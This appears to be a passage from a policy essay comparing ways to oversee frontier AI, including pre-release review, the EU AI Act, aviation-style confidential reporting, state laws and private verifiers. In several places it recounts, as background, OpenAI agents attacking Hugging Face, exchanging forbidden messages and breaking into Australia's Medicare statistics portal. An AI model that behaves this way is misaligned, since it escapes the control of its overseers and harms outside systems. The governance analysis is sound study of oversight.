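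The NSA can run tests that depend on secret intelligence, but it is poorly placed to share the results. A hospital regulator, for example, might learn little more than that a model had passed. The timing of the review is a bigger problem, because a review tied to release could easily have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded, so more people would learn what the testers found than under the NSA bill. The final decision would stay with developers, including OpenAI itself, which earn money from release.

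The blueprint, published less than six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, calls for incident reports about "deployed models". Under that wording, OpenAI might not have had to report the attack. The blueprint does call for periodic outside assessments of internal deployments and of how companies monitor them, which would provide some of the same information more slowly.

Both proposals let a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. This protects companies from the kind of official who held up purchases in Punjab, but it also means that a shortage of testers leads to automatic approval. Suppose the NSA has two teams, each of which needs 20 days per model, so it can finish six reviews in 60 days. If six developers each submit a new or substantially changed model every month, 12 models arrive in that time, and half could be released without a finished review. This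 resembles the case of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal, who approves projects she has had no time to read.

More funding would help CAISI. MeriTalk reports that the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre for three years. That is about ten times its present annual budget.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU already has a central overseer for general-purpose AI models. The AI Act of 2024 gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, exclusive power to supervise the companies that provide them. The companies' duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

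A provider must notify the Commission when a model reaches 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. The law then presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and, if these aren't enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Their access may extend to source code. The Commission can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not approve models before release.

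National authorities supervise most specific uses of AI, such as those in hospitals. Under the Act, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can send the Office formal alerts. On paper, these provisions connect the centre with the people on the spot better than anything in the American bills.

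Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it has led to harm, such as a death, damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that noticed agents misbehaving and stopped them before they caused harm might have nothing to report. The Commission is also badly placed to learn about classified threats, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. It is far from the developers, which are mostly American, and the studies of bank examiners suggest that distance matters even when the central office receives all the figures.

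### One body for the whole world

A failure at an American company can harm people in Australia, so some people want an international overseer. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp judged the idea by the record of treaties on trade, security and the environment.

They found that a single body can carry more political weight than several small ones and avoids duplicated work. It also makes participation easier for poor countries and civic groups, which can't afford to send people to a dozen separate negotiations. Easier participation is partly an information advantage, since those who are absent can't explain how a rule would affect them.

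A single body also limits forum shopping, in which governments or companies take an issue to whichever institution is likely to give them what they want. In the 1980s, the United States and its allies moved negotiations over intellectual property from a United Nations agency into trade talks, where they had more leverage. A developer that could choose between three international evaluators would be tempted to do something similar, which could carry risks like those seen when banks changed regulators.

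A single body can be slow, because many governments have to agree before it can start work or change its rules. It is also brittle, because there is nothing else to fall back on if it is badly designed or if one interest captures it. Its rules may have to be weak for every country to accept them, since strict rules put some countries off joining. Cihon and his co-authors conclude that a well-designed central body could be valuable but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

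These drawbacks apply mainly to a body that makes binding decisions. An international limit on models' abilities could take years to negotiate and would then rest on an outdated forecast, much as China's grain quotas did. A shared office for incident reports would need less agreement, because a country could join without giving up authority over its own companies. In the Medicare case, an office with a list of whom to call in each country would have worked slightly better than emailing a public tips inbox.

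### Reports to an agency that cannot punish

American aviation has kept the pooling of information separate from authority for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

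The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over them, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes what happened on a form with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may call the person for more detail. They then send the strip back with a date stamp and remove identifying details from the record. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The rest goes into a database that anyone can search, and instructive cases appear in a monthly newsletter.

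Before the reporter's name is removed, an experienced listener can ask by telephone what the reporter meant. The call captures some soft information that the forms alone would not.

People report for two reasons. First, the FAA's regulations forbid it to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Second, the stamped strip can protect them from a penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided that the violation was inadvertent, they filed the report within ten days, and they meet a few other conditions, such as a clean record for the previous five years. A pilot who has made a mistake therefore has a selfish reason to tell NASA about it quickly, which makes the scheme an example of what Hurwicz called incentive compatibility.

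The system can't force anyone to act on what it finds, and its reports don't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. It complements compulsory reporting, and airlines must still notify accident investigators of crashes and certain serious incidents.

The American AI proposals contain few arrangements like this. Under the FRONTIER Act, reports are confidential, but they go to the official who writes the rules and advises on emergency orders. State attorneys general can also opt in to receive them, and can sue developers that break the reporting rules. Developers would still report the incidents they clearly had to, because failing to do so could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. They would be much less likely to volunteer an odd result that might turn out to mean nothing, and the pooling example depends on those results. If legal protection raised the share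 of sightings that developers report from half to nine-tenths, the chance of catching the rare failure in that example would rise from 26% to 54%.

The June draft would have extended a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust rules. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for similar legal certainty about sharing lessons from incidents. A bill from Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, would support voluntary reporting of AI flaws.

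Copying the aviation system would not be simple. Hundreds of thousands of people fly, direct or repair aircraft, so a report without a name is hard to trace. There are only half a dozen frontier AI developers, so a description of an agent's behaviour may identify the company even after an analyst has removed every name. Anonymous reporting would probably work better for individual engineers than for companies. Someone on the OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in May could have described them to an outside analyst, who might have had a similar report from another company and known what to ask.

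The waiver is also harder to justify for AI. A pilot's inadvertent mistake is over by the time the report arrives, and the pilot has good reason not to repeat it, having been on board. A developer could report a dangerous practice, receive the protection and continue the practice. The protection would have to cover the report and not the practice, and it would have to lapse if the company failed to fix the problem.

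Finally, some organization has to fill NASA's role. CAISSI has the technical knowledge and no power to punish anyone, but its staff are said to have been reporting informally to the White House, which may make engineers hesitate to call.

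## Proposals that divide oversight among several bodies

The United States divides aviation oversight between NASA and the FAA. Several proposals for frontier AI would divide oversight much further, among states, sector regulators, private verifiers and the people AI affects. Much of the theory behind these proposals comes from Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who studied when several overlapping authorities govern better than one.

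### Police departments and irrigation canals

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren wrote about American metropolitan areas, where dozens of cities, counties and special districts provided water, schools and policing. Reformers wanted to merge these local governments. Ostrom and his co-authors called the existing arrangement polycentric because it had many formally independent centres of decision-making. They argued that these centres could work as a system if they took one another into account through competition, contracts and some common way of settling disputes. Researchers would have to find out whether the centres in a given city did so.

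Elinor Ostrom did some of that research on the police. In the early 1970s she and her students compared neighbourhoods around Indianapolis that had their own small police departments with similar neighbourhoods that the large city force patrolled. The small departments generally served residents at least as well. Her later work on 80 metropolitan areas found that departments rarely duplicated each other's services. The right size depended on the task, since small departments patrolled well but crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale.

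Ostrom is better known for studying shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that users would ruin such a resource unless the state controlled it or somebody owned it. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay on what her work means for AI, recounts that she found communities in Switzerland, Spain, Japan and the Philippines that had avoided this, some for centuries. She also found many that had failed.

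In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom listed what lasting systems for managing shared resources had in common. They had clear boundaries, so everyone knew who could use the resource. Their rules suited local conditions, and most of the people who had to follow the rules could help change them. The monitors were users or answered to the users. Penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders, disputes were inexpensive to settle, and the government let the users organise. In large systems, small groups were nested inside bigger ones. A 2010 review of 91 studies by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás broadly supported this list, though the studies were about natural resources.

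Irrigation shows why users shared what they knew. Where farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer waits nearby for the first to finish. He sees at once if his neighbour runs over time, and he objects because the water is his. Neither has to write a report, since watching the canal is part of farming. Around Valencia in Spain, associations of irrigators divide the water within each canal. Disputes between them go to a tribunal that has met outside the cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries.

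In the terms of the formal models, these farmers had very little bias about reporting. Each could easily see violations, and anyone who kept quiet about one lost water.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The companies that train frontier models are few and well known, so they meet the condition about boundaries. They do much worse on the others. OpenAI can't watch Anthropic's training runs the way a farmer can watch his neighbour's irrigation gate. A farmer who takes too much water harms other members of his association, who can fine him, while a dangerous model may harm people who have no say in the rules. Irrigators also improved their rules by trial and error, which is too dangerous when the rules are meant to limit severe risks.

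The conditions hold better for people who use these models at work. The Cosmos Institute essay gives the example of oncologists, who learn how an AI tool behaves by treating patients with it. A regulator cannot collect this knowledge beforehand, because it does not exist until doctors use the tool. The essay therefore proposes that professional bodies, universities and industry associations set norms in their own fields. A medical board could refuse to certify practices that use tools its members think unsafe, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a hospital's purchasing department could buy a different tool.

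One reader of the essay pointed out that Ostrom's fishermen both used the fishery and wanted to preserve it. Taxi drivers who judge the safety of self-driving cars have no such reason to be fair, since the cars may take their jobs. An oncologist may have a milder version of the same conflict. A profession's judgment of AI is probably most reliable where the tool helps its members without replacing them, though they may then judge it too favorably.

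The essay concedes that professional bodies can't break up the concentration of frontier AI in a few companies, and that protecting model weights and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities need coordination by a state or between states. It predicts that with many separate checks on use, developers would have to satisfy several overseers instead of capturing a single regulator.

Late in her career, Ostrom applied her ideas to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and countries should cut emissions in parallel without waiting for a global treaty, because they would try different methods and learn from them. The Cosmos Institute essay draws the same lesson for AI. The comparison between climate change and AI works for ordinary uses of AI, but not for severe risks. If the emitters responsible for half the world's emissions cut theirs by half, the total falls by a quarter. If five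 of six developers stop their models from helping to make a pathogen, a terrorist can use the sixth, and the risk may hardly fall.

### Three states and one set of developers

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, was the first American law on frontier AI. Its main requirements, according to Center Forward (2026), are that developers publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents to the state, and not punish whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 and became the first state to require outside audits, which are annual and begin in 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

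The laws concern very large harms. New York's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and New York and California impose some duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

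The public gets information from the published documents, and the state gets it from incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also treats disclosure as a way to gather the information that later policy will need. But a published safety framework mostly contains a company's promises. Illinois's audits are valuable because outsiders also need to know whether the company keeps those promises.

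Observers disagree about how much the states' approaches differ. Mondaq stresses that New York requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours and California within 15 days. Carnegie Endowment (2026) emphasises that New York largely copied California's approach. GW Regulatory Studies Center goes further and says the states seem to have deliberately coordinated their three laws, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit.

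The difference may not matter much to developers. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that each law covers any developer whose models people in that state can use. A company that meets New York's deadline will also meet California's. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws.

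This makes the state laws cheaper to comply with, but they then require nearly the same information and can miss the same things. Under California's law, a developer's loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if somebody is killed or injured. Nobody was killed or injured when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two months later, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a state agency to consider extending the reports to cover loss of control, among other measures. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published its recommendations for new legislation on 18 November. If other states have copied the narrow definition, each will have to amend it separately.

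### One model in a pacemaker and in a video game

Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, favours leaving most uses of AI to the agencies that already regulate each industry. He gives the example of one model in two products, a pacemaker and a video game. Suppose the model misreads its input once in 100,000 times. If a game uses 1,000 readings per session, it will do something odd about once in 100 sessions, and the player may not notice. A heart beats roughly 100,000 times a day, so a pacemaker would misjudge about one beat every day.

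If a general AI regulator set one tolerable error rate for a model used in both a game and a pacemaker, the rate would be far too strict for the game or far too lax for the pacemaker. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in America, already knows that a pacemaker needs a stricter limit. Hospitals must tell it within ten working days about deaths that a device may have caused, and cardiologists and patients can send their own reports. These people would notice the harm, and few of them gain by hiding it, though a hospital that fears a lawsuit might.

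Sanders (2026) notes in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* that American states are the main regulators of health care, education, insurance and professional licensing. A federal law that displaced too much state law could therefore remove the regulators closest to clinics and schools.

Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers cannot do the whole job. Sector regulators cannot do the whole job either. An FDA inspector, for example, has no way to check training data for security problems, make a model hard to trick, or watch for illicit requests. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists these among the tasks for which only a developer can take the main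 responsibility.

The sector approach is most likely to fail when the fault is in the model itself. The FDA may see a strange error in a scanner while a bank regulator sees a similar one in a loan system, and neither has a reason to tell the other. Updates make this worse. Ball reports that developers change some models almost weekly. A pacemaker's manufacturer can insist on one fixed version, but a hospital that uses an online assistant may find that the version it tested has been replaced within a month.

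### Who licenses, chooses and pays the verifier

Private verification is meant to combine public authority with expertise that governments struggle to hire. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that misses the target.

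Hayek might have approved of this division of labour, because officials don't need to know how to test a model. Competing firms discover that, and officials only have to measure the results. The arrangement suits a clinic's scheduling software, which makes errors often enough to count.

Judging private regulators by their records works badly for severe risks. Suppose a good regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 1% per developer per year, while a lax one lets it rise to 5%. Each has three clients for five years, or 15 developer-years. The chance of no catastrophe is 0.99¹⁵, or 86%, under the good regulator and 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, under the lax one. The lax regulator has almost an even chance of a perfect record, and it probably costs its clients less. To tell the two apart, the government would have to inspect how they work, which takes much of the expertise it had hoped to do without.

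Ball proposes a voluntary system in which a developer can ask a government-authorised private body to certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect the developer from tort liability (the duty to compensate people it has wrongfully harmed) when customers misuse its models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would oversee whole companies instead of single models, so they could also examine models that a developer uses only internally. They could also pass safety findings between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared the findings directly.

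The protection has a cost that the formal models make clear. Suppose existing law makes a developer pay half of the harm that misuse of its model does to outsiders. In the earlier example of spillovers, that cut its bias from 0.3 to 0.15, and the loss from letting it decide freely was 0.0225. Protection from liability puts the bias back to 0.3. A verifier that learned nothing about the model could then at best enforce a ceiling, with a loss of 0.054, which is more than twice as much. Ball's exchange is therefore a good one for the public only if the verifiers find out things that liability would not have led the developer to act on anyway. (If courts rarely make developers pay for misuse at present, the public gives up less.)

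It is also unclear which developers would opt in. A developer with something to hide has a reason to stay out, and outsiders could treat its refusal to join as a warning. But the developer whose customers cause the most harm gains the most from protection, so it may join.

California came close to enacting a similar scheme. Under an early version of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. According to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the bill came from Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal.

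Legislators dropped the presumption from the version that Newsom signed in September 2026. Under that version, the California Government Operations Agency designates independent verification organisations that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that developers don't have to hire one. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and lawyers do not yet know how much weight courts will give it.

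A companion law, AB 1405, requires everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register by 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would impair their objectivity. Nobody may work on the audit of a company where they were responsible for its subject matter in the previous 12 months, so an engineer could not leave a developer and audit her old project the next week. The rules can hardly ban audit fees, though, because developers could not hire auditors without paying them.

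The table compares California's scheme with the others, including the FRONTIER Act. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, that bill counts a developer as very large if it has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

| Scheme | Must a developer take part? | Who licenses the verifier? | What does the developer get? |
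|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Yes | The government | Permission to operate |
| Ball's proposal | No | The government | Protection from liability for customers' misuse |
| California's 2026 laws | No | A state agency | Evidence that may help it in court |
| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | Yes, if very large | The Commerce Department | Compliance with the law |

In each scheme the developer picks its verifier and presumably pays it. Gujarat's pollution auditors worked under that arrangement when they passed plants that broke the law. A government licence helps if an agency would revoke it, but a verifier will usually worry more about losing next year's contract. Under any of these schemes, a state could easily have its own agency assign the verifier and charge the developer a fee.

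Amuse on X worries instead that only three firms might qualify as verifiers and that each appointment might take nine months. It credits the FRONTIER Act with requiring the Government Accountability Office to examine the supply of verifiers every year. More verifiers would shorten the wait, but they would also make it easier for a developer to find a lenient one, unless someone else chooses the verifier.

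The public may also learn little from the audits. According to Mondaq, California's verification organisations must report annually to the state on their methods, governance and funding. An early version of SB 813 also called for yearly reports on whether existing safeguards were adequate against the risks verifiers had observed. Without a similar requirement, a verifier could find the same weakness at two companies, tell each of them separately, and have no duty to tell anyone else.

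### Evaluators inside the company

In September Sam Altman of OpenAI matched Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators permanent access equal to that of employees. Embedded evaluators could obtain soft information that an annual audit misses. In May a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging forbidden messages. An evaluator working in the same building might have heard about it over lunch and asked whether it had happened before. The studies of bank examiners support this idea, since banks took more risks once their examiners had moved away.

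The examiners, however, worked for an agency that could act on what they found. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that an outside evaluator at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. The paper proposes that each company first name the person who can halt a training run or a release, and record who objected to a decision before the company made it. A contract could later give an outsider the power to halt a run or release, and a law could eventually make that power permanent.

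These proposals would also have companies publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If a developer finishes a major update every 30 days and its evaluators need 45 days to check each one, they will have checked about eight of twelve updates by the end of a year. The company would have to skip tests or slow down, and anyone could see from the published times which it had done.

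*Who Can Say No?* supports its gradual approach with a review of fifty older mechanisms, nearly all of which began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. That is encouraging, but such lists tend to include rules that caught on and omit voluntary rules that companies quietly abandoned.

Amodei and Altman can withdraw the access they have promised evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to keep that access may soften a report, as METR acknowledged about its own drafting after the Hugging Face investigation. Newsom's order asked for advice on placing verification organisations inside frontier companies, which could make access a legal duty.

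The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is even looser. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it as a voluntary accord to "self-police". The accord gives no outside body a right to information, so the auditor's findings may not reach anyone beyond the board. It might help most inside the companies. OpenAI's leaders missed warnings that their own staff had seen, and a board committee that asked about such warnings every month could have helped.

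### Giving affected people a formal part

People affected by AI often know things that nobody in these arrangements would think to ask about. The Cosmos Institute essay, though critical of community control, accepts that a Kenyan who moderates content for an American company knows more about the strain of the job than an American academic can. The Distributed AI Research Institute acted on this idea by paying data workers in Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany to document their own working conditions.

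Some campaigners want to go further and give affected communities authority over AI. The essay objects that nobody has explained which community should decide, or what happens when two communities disagree. It adds that the people who attend community meetings may not resemble everyone else. If 2% of those affected feel very strongly about a model and are 20 times as likely as the rest to attend, they will make up 29% of attendees. Their complaints may all be true, but a regulator who judged the public's priorities by counting attendees would get them badly wrong.

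This is a much stronger objection to giving the meeting a vote than to listening to what people say there. A single accurate account of how a model mistreats people is useful however unusual the speaker is. Kananga's tax collectors likewise gained a good deal by consulting the chiefs before setting out. SB 813 provides for this kind of consultation by requiring the state agency to convene working groups of stakeholders on audit standards and report their findings to the Legislature. It gives them no part in individual audits, where a nurse might point out something the auditor missed.

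The working groups could still be useless if only companies and professional campaigners have time to attend. Paying participants, as the data workers' project did, would help, as would choosing some of them by lot.

### What fifty laboratories could learn

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* applies the phrase "laboratories of democracy" to state AI laws and finds that lawmakers agree on broad aims but differ over definitions and scope. States can learn from one another only if their rules differ in ways that change what companies do, someone measures the results the same way in every state, and the states share those results.

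The three frontier laws cannot be tested by comparing states. A developer that trains one model for the whole country cannot train it both with and without California's rules, so no other state can serve as a comparison. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer makes a related argument against state regulation, that states stop working as laboratories when one or two large ones in effect set the rule for everyone. He is right about the experiment. Whether the rule is too heavy is a separate question, which comparing states could not settle for frontier models.

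States can still learn from experience in administering these laws, though one state can do so about as well as three. New York's office may discover that developers cannot say much within 72 hours, and Illinois may find that its auditors never get the access they need. Other states could then copy the better practice.

Rules for particular uses are much better suited to experiment. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 14 states that passed laws in 2026 on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, or on something similar. Eight have Republican governments and six have Democratic governments, so comparing the states would not simply measure the difference between the parties.

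Suppose researchers track how much the rate of serious complaints about chatbots changes in each state over a year, and this change normally varies between states with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If all 14 states passed the same law, a comparison with the other 36 would have a standard error of

10 × √(1/14 + 1/36) ≈ 3.1 points

Researchers could then detect an effect of about 6 points. If every state passed a different law, they would have to compare each one separately with the 36. The standard error would be about 10 points, so they could detect only an effect of roughly 20 points or more. Researchers would therefore learn very little from fifty different rules and much more from two or three shared versions. States could agree on the versions in advance and still choose among them freely.

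The states would also need to count complaints in the same way, or a state with a good hotline would appear to have the most dangerous chatbots. Companies would have to treat users differently in different states. If a company applied the strictest law nationwide to save trouble, comparing its results across states would show no difference, even if that law had worked very well.

### Duplicates, leniency and gaps

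Reporting one incident to several offices takes more of the developer's time, some of it wasted, but it can also be a safeguard. Ostrom noticed that lasting systems had more than one way to catch a violation. If three offices each independently overlook one serious report in five, all three will overlook the same report only once in 125. But busy officials tend to assume that another office is handling the report, and if each office assumes this, their failures won't be independent.

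Duplicates can also create false patterns. If California and New York each publish an anonymous summary of the same incident, a reader may think it happened twice, and two apparent incidents may be enough to trigger an investigation. A shared reference number would solve this with almost no extra work.

The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* predicts that states will compete for investment by cutting their rules, but offers no evidence. The prediction looks weak for frontier models, because a developer that moved from California to Texas would still have users in California and so still fall under SB 53. Illinois, if anything, raised the standard. Lenient oversight is a greater danger where companies can choose their overseer, as they can with private verifiers.

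The opposite complaint, that states impose too many conflicting rules on AI companies, also seems exaggerated. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, an opinion piece, cites an Institute for Family Studies survey that found 276 state laws on AI from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. The rest did things like fund research or set up task forces, so a private use of AI may well have no specific rule.

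All of these bodies could miss the same event. When OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, nobody died or was hurt, so California's rule on loss of control would not have required a report. A health regulator like the FDA would have had no remit, because the agent was doing research for its developer and was not part of a medical device. A private verifier would have looked only if OpenAI had hired one and included such agents in the audit. An embedded evaluator might have found the intrusion in the logs, but would have had to think to search billions of runs for it.
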